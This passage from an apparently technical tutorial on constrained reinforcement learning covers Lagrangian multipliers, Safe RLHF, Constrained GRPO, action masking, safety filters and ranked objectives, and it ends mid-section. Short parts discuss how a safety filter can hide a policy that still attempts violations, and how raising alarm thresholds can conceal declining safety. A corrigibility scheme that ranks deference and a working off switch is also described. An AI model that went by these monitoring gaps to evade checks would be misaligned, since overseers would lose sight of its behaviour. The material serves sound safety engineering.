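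| Suspected causes | The critic may underestimate the energy penalty |
| Not tested | Retraining with a higher weight; wards that open next year |

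## Adjusting the penalty during training to meet a stated limit

The engineers now know that policy A's energy weight is too low, but with a fixed penalty they would have to guess a higher weight and train again. The *Lagrangian method* adjusts the weight within a single training run. The designer states the limit, and the training program raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below it. Researchers call this changing weight a *multiplier*.

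### The update rule

With a multiplier λ on energy, the robot maximises

D(e) − λ(e − 10)

which is called the *Lagrangian*. Training alternates between two steps. The policy trains for a while at the current λ, and then the program measures the policy's average cost and applies

λ ← the larger of 0 and λ + η(cost − limit)

where η (eta) is a step size. The multiplier stops at zero because a negative one would reward the robot for using energy. At any given λ, the policy learns exactly as it would under a fixed penalty of λ on all energy use, since the two objectives differ only by the constant 10λ. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

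The robot's best response to a multiplier λ is to use 17 − 10λ units. Suppose λ starts at zero and the robot reaches its best response in every round.

| Round | λ with η = 0.05 | Energy | λ with η = 0.2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 11.75 | 0 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 3 |

With η = 0.05, the excess halves in every round. Energy settles at 10 units and λ at 0.7, the shadow price, which the designer didn't need to know in advance. With η = 0.2, the first excess raises λ to 1.4, twice the shadow price. The robot's energy use drops to 3 units (slightly below the range given for the delivery curve), and λ then falls back to zero because energy is below the limit. In general, each round multiplies the excess by 1 − 10η, so energy settles at the limit for any η strictly between 0 and 0.2.

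The alternating robot averages 10 units of energy, and its multiplier averages 0.7. A log of these averages would therefore show perfect compliance and the correct shadow price, even though the robot goes seven units over the limit in every second round and never uses exactly 10. It also averages only about 15.6 deliveries per shift instead of 18. The engineers have to look at each round separately, because averaging cancels the excess in one round against the slack in the next.

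### Damping the swings

Real policies rarely reach their best response before the multiplier changes again. Suppose the robot's policy moves only a fifth of the way to its best response in each round, with η = 0.05, the step size that worked before. The robot now stays over the limit for six rounds, while λ rises to about 1.2. Energy then falls to 7.7 units before recovering.

Tessler and colleagues deal with this by changing the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. They prove that if the multiplier's step size shrinks towards zero relative to the policy's, training settles on a policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, and it doesn't show that the resulting policy earns the most reward. A slower multiplier also takes longer to correct a violation.

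Another remedy comes from control engineering. A proportional-integral (PI) controller adds a term that responds to the current excess:

penalty weight = λ + K(cost − limit)

With K = 0.2, the slow robot uses 17, 13.5 and then 11.75 units, the same amounts as when it responded at once. The penalty weight starts at 1.75 and falls towards 0.7 as the excess shrinks. But K has to suit the learner, because K = 0.2 would make the swings grow for a robot that responds at once. PID control adds a third term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing.

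The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty on the squared violation to the multiplier term. A squared penalty alone never brings the robot down to exactly 10 units, but adding the multiplier term with λ at 0.7 does, because that term already cancels the gain from going over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues note that PI control is equivalent to this method. They tested PI control on the problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, which no fixed weight on the whole cost can solve. Plain multiplier updates oscillated or got stuck at one end of the range. With enough damping, training reached the correct answer and shadow price at limits from 0.1 to 0.8.

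The correction can also depend on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. In CSPO, the method proposed by Belouadah and colleagues, the weight during a violation is

λ + α · (excess) / ‖∇g‖²

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters and α, between 0 and 1, sets how forcefully to correct. If a small change to the policy would change the cost a lot, the correction is gentle, which avoids overshooting. If the cost barely responds, the correction is stronger. The extra term disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the problem.

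Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its average cost was within the limit on all nine. An ordinary multiplier method exceeded the limit on four tasks and a PID version on a different set of four, in most cases by less than two units. The PID version also earned far less reward than the ordinary one on all four navigation tasks, although it beat CSPO on the half-cheetah. These figures average the middle half of the results from late in training, so they leave out the worst quarter. CSPO also used a different α for each family of tasks. Belouadah and colleagues warn that noisy estimates of the cost gradient could weaken the method.

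### Reading a multiplier

A multiplier near zero usually means that its limit isn't binding. If the hospital allowed 20 units of energy, the robot would use 17 and λ would stay at zero. But λ also starts at zero, so a low value may only mean that it hasn't had time to rise. When Ramirez and colleagues retrained the classifier from their 70% test with a very small step size, its multiplier had reached only 0.2 after 10,000 updates and the average probability was still about 50%. Anyone reading a multiplier should therefore also check whether its limit is being met. Meeting one limit can also satisfy another. If the energy limit makes the robot drive slowly enough to avoid close passes, the close-pass multiplier may fall to zero, then rise again when someone loosens the energy limit.

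When the multiplier is steady and the constrained quantity is at its limit, the multiplier estimates how much the training loss would rise per unit of tightening the limit. In the same classification task, the multiplier settled at about 1.83 for a wide range of step sizes, so requiring one more percentage point of probability would raise the training loss by about 0.018.

This reading depends on how the program defines the cost and the multiplier. The hospital's energy limit applies to every shift, so the engineers might measure only each shift's excess over 10 units and require that excess to be zero. The multiplier could then rise but never fall, because an excess can't be negative. With η = 0.2, it would jump to 1.4, twice the shadow price, and stay there while the robot correctly used 10 units. Some programs also scale the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to add up to 1.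 The robot's weights would then be about 0.41 on energy and 0.59 on deliveries, and the shadow price would be the energy weight divided by the delivery weight.

Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the hospital also required 19 deliveries per shift. The robot can make only 18 on 10 units, so it would settle between 10 and 11.6 units and break both requirements. Both multipliers would then keep rising. But a multiplier can also grow for a long time because the learner hasn't yet found a policy that complies. If the program caps the multiplier, an impossible limit may instead keep it near the cap.

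### Multipliers against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues took the 20 fixed weights from the classification task, none of which had hit the 70% target, and reused them as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of them brought the average probability to within one percentage point of the target. The five failures were the smallest values, including zero, which never moves the multiplier. The multiplier settled at 1.83, in the gap between two of the fixed weights they tried, 1 and 2.15.

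Unlike a fixed weight, the step size doesn't change which problem training solves, only how well training solves it, so a wide range of step sizes can work. The extra computation was about 5% per run on this task and under 2% on a larger one. However, this task was to train a linear classifier on 400 points, with none of the noise that a reinforcement learner faces.

The torque experiments by Tessler and colleagues are closer to the delivery robot's problem, and their results are more mixed. With an adjustable multiplier, three of the six simulated robots met the 25% torque limit, and the other three ended between 25.2% and 26.7%. The half-cheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, after earning nothing with a fixed weight of 0.1. The walker did worse than with that fixed weight, earning 592 instead of 824. The ant used only 15.2% torque, so its multiplier should still have been falling,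 which suggests that training hadn't settled.

### Direct Behavior Specification

Fixed weights become much harder to find when there are several limits. Roy and colleagues measured this for a video-game character that had to reach a goal, trying seven values for each weight. When the character only had to look at a marker 90% of the time, all seven weights met the requirement and many gave good performance. When it also had to stay off lava 99% of the time, only two of the 49 combinations met both requirements and did the task well. A third requirement, to avoid running out of energy, raised the number of combinations to 343, and none of them worked. A finer or smarter search might have found some, but each attempt took a full training run.

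Ordinary multipliers didn't solve this problem either. According to the games company Ubisoft, where two of the researchers interned, an agent with five limits became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal. Roy and colleagues' framework, Direct Behavior Specification, made two changes.

They first made the multipliers share a fixed total:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Here zₖ is the number that rises while limit k is broken, a₀ is a constant, and the weight left over goes to the main reward. One limit can still dominate training, but its multiplier can't exceed 1, so it can't cause huge, destabilising updates. But several broken limits can leave almost no weight for the task, so Roy and colleagues added the success requirement described earlier. While the agent is failing at the task, the main reward takes its weight from that requirement's multiplier. With both changes,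 the agent learned the task under all five limits. The method also worked in a more complex 3D world with the same multiplier settings.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied multipliers to training language models on human feedback. They asked people to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative. People also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which learned to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

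Dai and colleagues first required the cost to be at most zero for every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin to control how often harmful answers occur. Limiting the average led to the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues later criticised. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and more harmless than the original.

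*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also handle images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost)

where α is a step size and a cost above zero counts as a violation. The multiplier can then never become negative, but it responds slowly when it is small. For small steps, λ changes by about α · λ² times the average cost, so a multiplier that has shrunk to a tenth of its former value responds a hundred times more slowly. After a long safe period, it could be slow to react to new harm.

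Later methods changed what the limit covers or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

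### Constrained GRPO on driving and arithmetic

Constrained GRPO, by Girgis and colleagues, combines multipliers with group-normalised training. It normalises each reward and cost separately before applying the weights, and its multipliers add up to a fixed total, as in Direct Behavior Specification.

Their driving test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans the next four seconds of driving from a road scene. A plan scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or runs a red light. Otherwise, its score depends on progress, comfort, lane keeping and the distance it keeps from a possible collision. The model had already learned from recorded driving. Girgis and colleagues then trained it further, using either fixed weights or multipliers adjusted toward 99% compliance with the rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction. The table shows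 results on real road scenes.

| Training | No collision | Stayed on the road | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights, summed first | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Multipliers, summed first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

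With equal fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the road much more often, and its score fell by almost a third. The best fixed weights still left the score slightly lower than before. Both versions with multipliers raised the score, so most of the gain came from the multipliers, and normalising each term first added a little more. Further tuning might have improved the fixed-weight results, and the paper gives one figure per method, without a spread over repeated runs.

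PPO-Lagrangian, an older multiplier method that uses a critic, scored 0.737 on the same scenes. On harder, synthetic scenes, where the car starts out of position, it scored 0.536, slightly better than Constrained GRPO's 0.516. Constrained GRPO's main advantage may therefore be that it doesn't need a critic.

The multipliers also showed why summing first is risky. In that version, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum of 1, but the model stayed below 99% compliance throughout training and kept making more progress. Constrained GRPO met the limit in training, so the fault lay in summing first, which can make the effective weights differ greatly from the multipliers. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded that the limit was impossible to meet. Later in the Constrained GRPO run, collisions became more common, and the multiplier for collisions rose while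 the one for staying on the road fell.

The arithmetic test used school-level word problems. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set limits on how often an answer could be wrong, badly formatted or not a whole number. They compared the results with those of GDPO, which keeps the weights fixed.

| Model size | Correctness required in training | Correct on test, Constrained GRPO | Correct on test, GDPO | Average tokens, Constrained GRPO | Average tokens, GDPO |
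|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 293 | 297 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 350 | 330 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 257 | 127 |

The difference is clearest in the largest model. With GDPO, its answers became half as long but its accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, a tradeoff that the limit on wrong answers discouraged. PPO-Lagrangian did about as well at this size, with 89.1% of answers correct, but used 328 tokens per answer.

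### Limits that fail on new data

All three models met their correctness requirements on the training problems but missed them on the test problems by 4 to 10 percentage points. Girgis and colleagues call this shift small, but any shortfall means the requirement is not met. The driving model also missed its 99% target for staying on the road, by about 6 points on real scenes and 16 on synthetic ones.

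Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, and add that fixed penalties have the same problem. One precaution is to update the multiplier using costs from examples that the policy doesn't train on, so that memorised answers don't count as compliance. Another is to set a stricter limit in training than in the written requirement, but the stricter limit can be hard to meet. If the 10-point gap stayed the same, the 3-billion-parameter model would have to get every training problem right to reach 90% on the test.

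### Violations during training

A multiplier that starts at zero lets the policy break the limit until it has grown large enough. This may not matter in a simulator, but it does if the robot is learning in a real hospital. Starting with a high multiplier helps. If λ starts at 1 and η is 0.05, a robot that responds at once uses 7 units, then 8.5, then 9.25, and approaches the limit from below. The designer needs a rough upper bound on the shadow price to choose the starting value, but an overestimate loses only some early deliveries, because the multiplier then falls.

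Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, avoid the delay by calculating the weights directly from how close a robot is to its limits. With a single limit, the penalty's share of the total weight is

(estimated penalty / limit)²

up to a maximum of 1. At half the limit, the penalty gets a quarter of the weight, and at the limit it gets all of it. A four-legged robot trained in this way learned to walk in the real world within an hour without falling. In a simulation of a 60-kilogram robot, the method kept violations close to zero throughout training. But so did a well-chosen fixed penalty, with three violations in 25,000 steps, after a search for the right weight. A fixed penalty can therefore be the safer choice during training if someone has already found a good weight, since it applies at full strength from the first step.

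### Which policy to keep

Even when the multiplier behaves well, the policy from the last round may not meet the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multipliers keep updating and the policy always responds optimally, its behaviour meets every requirement on average over time, assuming some policy could meet them all by a margin. The average reward also comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the most by which a single step's reward can differ from its required level. But the guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, so the policy at any chosen round may not be close to the best one, as the patrol task showed.

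The robot that can only drive fast, using 120 units, or slowly, using 80, has the same problem. With a limit of 100 and η = 0.001, its multiplier rises from zero and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.08, on either side of the shadow price of 0.075. The robot drives fast in one round and slowly in the next, so over time it averages 100 units and 10.5 parcels, the best possible result. However, the policy saved at the end either exceeds the limit by 20 units or delivers 1.5 fewer parcels per shift than that average. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 0.075, but the policy would still switch.

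If the limit applies to an average, the engineers can save both policies and choose between them at random for each shift. If it applies to every shift, as the hospital's energy limit does, they should test several saved policies on new shifts and keep the best one that meets all the limits, even if it isn't the last one saved.

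## Enforcing a limit when the policy acts

A multiplier changes what a policy learns, but it doesn't stop the policy from breaking a limit on a particular shift once training ends. The engineers can instead put a check between the policy and the motors to block forbidden actions. They can also end the shift when the robot breaks a limit, show the robot how much of its budget remains, or rank its objectives so that extra deliveries never make up for a violation. These methods treat each limit separately, so violations are easier to trace than with a summed reward.

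### Masking forbidden actions

A *mask* removes forbidden actions from the policy's options and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

π⁺(a) = π(a) · m(a) / Σ π(b) · m(b)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives action a, m(a) is 1 if the rules allow the action and 0 if they don't, and the sum covers every action b. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres from a patient, and its policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 to full speed, 0.3 to half speed and 0.1 to waiting. Masking full speed raises half speed to 0.75 and waiting to 0.25. The robot then can't make a close pass, no matter how many deliveries that would gain.

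The designer needs a rule for when each action is allowed, and every state needs at least one allowed action, or the formula divides by zero. The robot also has to recognise the situations the rule covers. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that plays Sudoku from a picture of the grid. It may write a 1 in a cell only if no other cell in that row or column holds a 1, so it has to read the digits to apply the rule. Their method trains the agent to read them, using labels that record only whether each move led to a violation. The method substantially reduced violations during training but can't rule them out, because the agent may misread the state and needs some violations to learn from.

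Training does little to lower the policy's original probability for a masked action, because the probabilities after masking depend only on how the allowed actions compare with one another. Full speed could therefore keep its original probability of 0.6 throughout training. If someone later removed the mask, the robot might drive past patients at full speed.

Masks can also rule out a known exploit. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it with two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft earned reward for closing the distance, which it could also do by grabbing the debris and pulling it in. So they multiplied every arm command by a number that rises from almost zero at 95 centimetres to about 0.97 at 45 centimetres, which means the arms can barely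 move until the spacecraft has flown close enough. They also changed the reward to discourage reaching out early. The grasp became unreliable only when they removed both measures, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward change alone would have failed.

### Moving an action into the allowed range

Speed and acceleration vary continuously, so a designer can't list every forbidden value. *Projection* replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.2 metres per second and the limit near people is 0.5, the robot drives at 0.5. When several quantities must be set at once, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed combination closest to the policy's output.

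Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, rescale the policy's output instead. At each decision, they calculate the lowest and highest safe acceleration for each joint of a robot arm. The network outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the joint receives

acceleration = lowest + (1 + m)/2 · (highest − lowest)

With a safe range from −2 to 1, an output of 0.5 gives an acceleration of 0.25. Each output gives a different, safe acceleration, whereas projection changes every proposed speed above 0.5 to 0.5.

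They trained a simulated arm to move as fast as possible within its limits and compared this method with two penalties. One set the reward to zero during a violation, and the other reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of its position or speed limit. The table shows results from 1,000 movements per setting, on a scale where the best possible average speed is about 0.92.

| Method | Average speed, 240 decisions a second | Movements with a violation | Average speed, 20 decisions a second | Movements with a violation |
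|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled to the safe range | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| No reward during a violation | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The gradual penalty discouraged speeds well within the limit, so a policy trained with a better-designed penalty might have been faster. Unlike the calculated range, though, no penalty guarantees that the policy will stay within the limit.

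Calculating that range requires looking beyond the next step. A joint moving quickly towards its position limit may be safe for the next tenth of a second but be unable to stop in time. Kiemel and Kröger therefore allow an acceleration only if a safe one will also exist at every later decision. Enforcing the delivery robot's energy limit also requires looking ahead. Suppose the robot has 2 units left in its budget and a delivery takes 1.5 units each way. Checking only the next step would let the robot set off, and it would run out of budget on the way back.

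*Physical AI* (2026) describes predictive filters that check whether a safe backup route would still exist after the proposed action. It also lists what any safety filter needs, including a recent estimate of the state, a correction the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

A filter need not make the policy worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible, learning with the filter converges to the best safe policy, provided the learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary decision problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains and operates with the same filter, so it experiences the effects of corrections and learns to avoid needless ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also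 penalizes the policy for the gap between its proposed action and the corrected one. A badly chosen penalty weight can't let an unsafe action through, because the filter still corrects the action.

### What a correction reveals and what it can hide

Each correction gives the engineers a record of which limit mattered, when and why. An invented log for one shift might look like this:

| Time | Proposed action | Executed action | Limit | Cause |
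|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Full speed | Half speed | Close passes | Person 0.4 metres away |
| 11:32 | Deliver to the east wing | Return to depot | Energy | Trip needs 3 units and 2 remain |
| 13:05 | Full speed | Stop | Close passes | No signal from the distance sensor |

With a summed reward, all three events might appear only as a slightly lower score. But the log records only the immediate cause. To find out why the policy proposed full speed beside a patient, the engineers may need the split critic or the checks on its inputs described earlier.

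Logging both actions matters because a filter can hide a policy that never learned the limit. Suppose policy B still attempts 0.4 close passes per shift and the filter stops 39 out of 40. The robot then makes 0.01 per shift, which meets the hospital's limit. In general,

actual violations = attempted violations × share the filter misses

If a dirty sensor raises the share of attempts the filter misses from one in 40 to one in ten, policy B makes 0.04 close passes per shift, four times the limit. A policy that attempts only 0.02 close passes per shift would make 0.002. Someone who sees only the executed actions can't tell these policies apart until the filter degrades. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore recommends that logs distinguish proposed from executed actions. It also warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

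*Learning When to Act* (2026) presents a method that learns both what command to send and how long to wait before the next one. In a version that learned only the commands, with the waiting time fixed, the safety mechanism intervened on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum-balancing task. The system had in effect fallen back on a standard, non-learned controller. Someone who logged only the pendulum's position might not have noticed this.

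### Ending the episode

Some designers end the episode as soon as the policy breaks a limit. Suppose policy A spreads its 14 units of energy and 20 deliveries evenly over a shift. If the shift ends when A has used 10 units, A has made only about 14 deliveries, compared with 18 for a policy that plans to use 10 units. The designer only needs a way to detect the violation, not a penalty weight or a model of the robot.

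The loss depends on when the violation happens, though. The robot loses almost a whole shift of deliveries for a close pass in the first minute and almost nothing for one in the last minute. Ending the episode therefore works like a penalty that shrinks as the shift goes on, and only if the robot expects to gain from continuing, as the lunar robot showed.

The debris-catching spacecraft learned with a milder version, also used in the lunar study, in which a violation removes a share δ of all future reward. The share is

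δ = the largest, over all limits, of p · min(excess / scale, 1)

where p is the most that a limit can remove and the scale tracks the largest recent violation of that limit. Dividing by the scale makes forces and speeds comparable, but it can also make a limit almost ineffective. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while holding the debris, but it approaches at about 0.1. The approach breaks the limit by 0.09, which sets the scale. If the spacecraft then exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the capture, the excess is only 11% of the scale. With p at 0.25, δ is about 0.03.

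Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues fixed this by splitting the limit in two. A loose limit of 0.08 always applies, and the tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight limit now has its own scale, so the same excess gives a δ of about 0.5. They also doubled p, which accounts for a factor of two in the increase in δ. The problem was the scale, but someone who saw only that the original limit had little effect might have raised its weight instead.

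In 1,000 simulated trials, the trained policy captured the debris and stopped its rotation 99.5% of the time. A separate count for each limit showed no collisions with the spacecraft's body, excessive contact force on 0.27% of steps, and excessive drift during contact on 1.43%. But cutting off future reward affects only training. Nothing in the system prevented the trained policy from exceeding the drift limit, which it did on 28.7% of steps when tested on debris that tumbled up to 2.6 times as fast as in training.

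### Carrying the budget in the state

A robot with 1 unit of energy left should behave differently from one with 6 units left, even in the same corridor. It can do this only if its state includes the remaining budget. The robot must therefore be able to measure how much of each budget it uses as it acts, which also gives the designer a running record of how fast each budget is falling.

Experiments by Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that adding the budget to the state is not enough by itself. They trained versions of their agent on a simulated driving task with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Some versions limited the average cost, and others limited the average excess over the budget, so low-cost episodes couldn't offset high-cost ones.

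| Budget in the state | What the limit covers | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Average excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes, trained on many budgets | Average excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

When the limit applied to average cost, adding the budget to the agent's state barely changed how often it went over budget. It went over less often when the limit applied to the excess, but every version with that limit also showed the agent its budget. Even the best version went over in 0.7% of episodes, because the agent only learns to stay within the budget and nothing blocks actions that would exceed it.

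When each cost has its own budget, loosening one at a time shows which limit is reducing the agent's reward. On a harder driving task, the agent had separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases moving. With all three at zero, its reward was −0.33. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the reward to 2.36, and raising only the vase-movement budget increased it to 6.58. Raising both increased it to 13.30, a gain larger than the two separate gains combined. Testing limits one at a time can therefore understate how much they restrict the agent together. The test needed no retraining because the budgets are inputs to the policy.

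The hospital's limit on close passes applies to an average over many shifts, so a running total for it has to carry over from one shift to the next. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a total z of violations minus the permitted amount and change the reward at each step to

task reward + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step. Φ is zero when z is at or below zero, then rises ever more steeply, and finally rises in a straight line. For the delivery robot, each shift would lower z by the permitted 0.01 and each close pass would raise it by 1. Suppose Φ(z) is 5z² for z between 0 and 2, and 20(z − 1) above that. A shift with one close pass loses 4.9 points if z was 0, 14.8 if it was 1, and 19.8 if it was 2 or more. After 100 clean shifts in a row, z is −1 and the next close pass loses nothing. The robot has earned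 it, which is exactly what a limit of 0.01 on the average allows.

The total therefore acts as a multiplier, but the reward formula never changes. Φ resembles the potentials used in reward shaping, and its intermediate values cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(final total), which here is the penalty the designer wants. For problems small enough for a table of states, Yu and colleagues prove that lost reward and total violations both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. They contrast their reward with that of *Saute RL*, which is minus infinity once the budget runs out and therefore suits a limit that must hold in every episode.

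### Ranking the objectives

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) rank objectives instead of weighting them. The agent forecasts each objective separately. It keeps only the actions whose forecast on the top objective is within a small tolerance τ (tau) of the best, then picks the one with the best forecast on the next objective.

Suppose the delivery robot ranks avoiding close passes above deliveries, with a tolerance of 0.002 close passes.

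| Action | Forecast close passes | Forecast deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| Half speed | 0.020 | 7.0 |
| Detour | 0.021 | 7.4 |

The ranking removes full speed, and would do so even if full speed were expected to yield 100 deliveries. Half speed and the detour are within the tolerance of each other, so the robot takes the detour. A log can record which objective removed each action.

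The tolerance applies to every decision, so small losses add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) once learning has converged. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.002, the bound is 0.2 discounted close passes, 20 times the hospital's limit for a shift. A tolerance of 0.0001 would lower the bound to 0.01.

Ranking objectives by priority doesn't use a stated limit, which helps if nobody knows what level of safety is achievable. But a robot that ranks saving energy above making deliveries will park. The designer can avoid this by making the first priority to minimize energy use above 10 units. Every policy that stays within 10 units then ties on the first priority, and the robot picks the one that makes the most deliveries.

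The researchers also developed a version for policies trained with gradients, which uses multipliers to keep each higher-ranked objective close to the level it has already reached. Neither version guarantees safety during training. The researchers compared their methods with three constrained ones, including the one by Tessler and colleagues, in three simulated tasks with ten runs each. In a grid with unsafe squares, one ranked method was the safest but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. At a busy road junction, cars trained with each method had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, though they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a serious failure for a designer with a firm collision limit.

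Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives for an AI assistant that should stay open to correction and shutdown. In order, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi contrasts this with merging all norms into one learned reward, but still adds the five scores together, with weights α₁ to α₅. The weights are far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. For example, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects must satisfy

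α₄ > (2B / |c|) · α₅

where B is the largest possible task score, positive or negative, and |c| is the smallest irreversible effect that counts. If both B and α₅ are 1 and |c| is 0.5, α₄ must be above 4. If |c| is 0.01, it must be above 200. This is a fixed penalty with a guarantee, and the guarantee depends on the task score having a known maximum and violations having a known minimum size. Without a minimum size, no finite weight would be enough.

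The proof for a single decision allows for errors. The probability of a failure is at most the total error multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions when |c| is 0.5 and give a factor of 3.2, so the probability of a failure is at most 3.2% when the total error is 0.01. Doubling every weight wouldn't help, because it would also double the effect of an error in each score.

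The guarantee for many steps hardly applies to agents that plan ahead. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B. The margin for irreversible effects is always smaller than α₄, and M is always more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a γ discounts a reward two steps away to less than 1.3% of its full value.

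### The building-control study

Chen and colleagues compared penalties and limits while keeping everything else the same. They used a competition in which one program controls the heating, cooling and ventilation of commercial buildings it has never seen. The score, where lower is better, is the weighted sum described earlier, with weights of 0.6 on discomfort and 0.2 each on energy cost and carbon emissions. The researchers treated comfort as a requirement that every room stay within its temperature band.

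The first tests used controllers that plan with a model. Every five minutes, the controller predicts how each possible setting would change the room temperatures and picks the best one. One version had a *hard* limit and considered only settings that it predicted would keep every room within its band. The others had a *soft* limit, which added a penalty for each degree outside the band. The table shows scores in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

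| Comfort limit | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, penalty 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, penalty 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Soft, penalty 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Soft, penalty 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The soft and hard limits gave the same results at the largest penalty, as the theory of exact penalties predicts, but at the smallest penalty the controller did almost nothing to maintain comfort.

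The rows for 10,000 and 3,000 also give an estimate of comfort's shadow price. On the training scenarios, lowering the penalty raised discomfort by 1.47, or 0.88 after the score's weight of 0.6, and reduced energy and carbon by 0.22. Each extra unit of unweighted discomfort therefore reduced energy and carbon by about 0.15. The competition's weight of 0.6 is 3.9 times that, so the score gives comfort much more weight than the energy and carbon needed to provide it.

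A penalty of 10,000 scored best on the training scenarios but 3.9% worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings. The controller with this penalty was more than 1% worse in only six of the 48 buildings. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The shadow price varies with building and climate, so a penalty that is high enough in one place may be too low in another. A cautious designer could have chosen 100,000, which scored only 0.2% worse on the training scenarios. On the competition's own hidden buildings, the hard limit and the penalty of 10,000 scored nearly the same.

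The researchers trained the three groups of learned policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. One group used the competition's score as its fixed penalty, and the Lagrangian group had a multiplier on discomfort. For the third group, the software projected each proposed combination of airflow and heat onto the set of combinations that the model predicted would keep the room comfortable. The table shows the total loss in thousandths, with discomfort in brackets, for four test buildings kept out of training.

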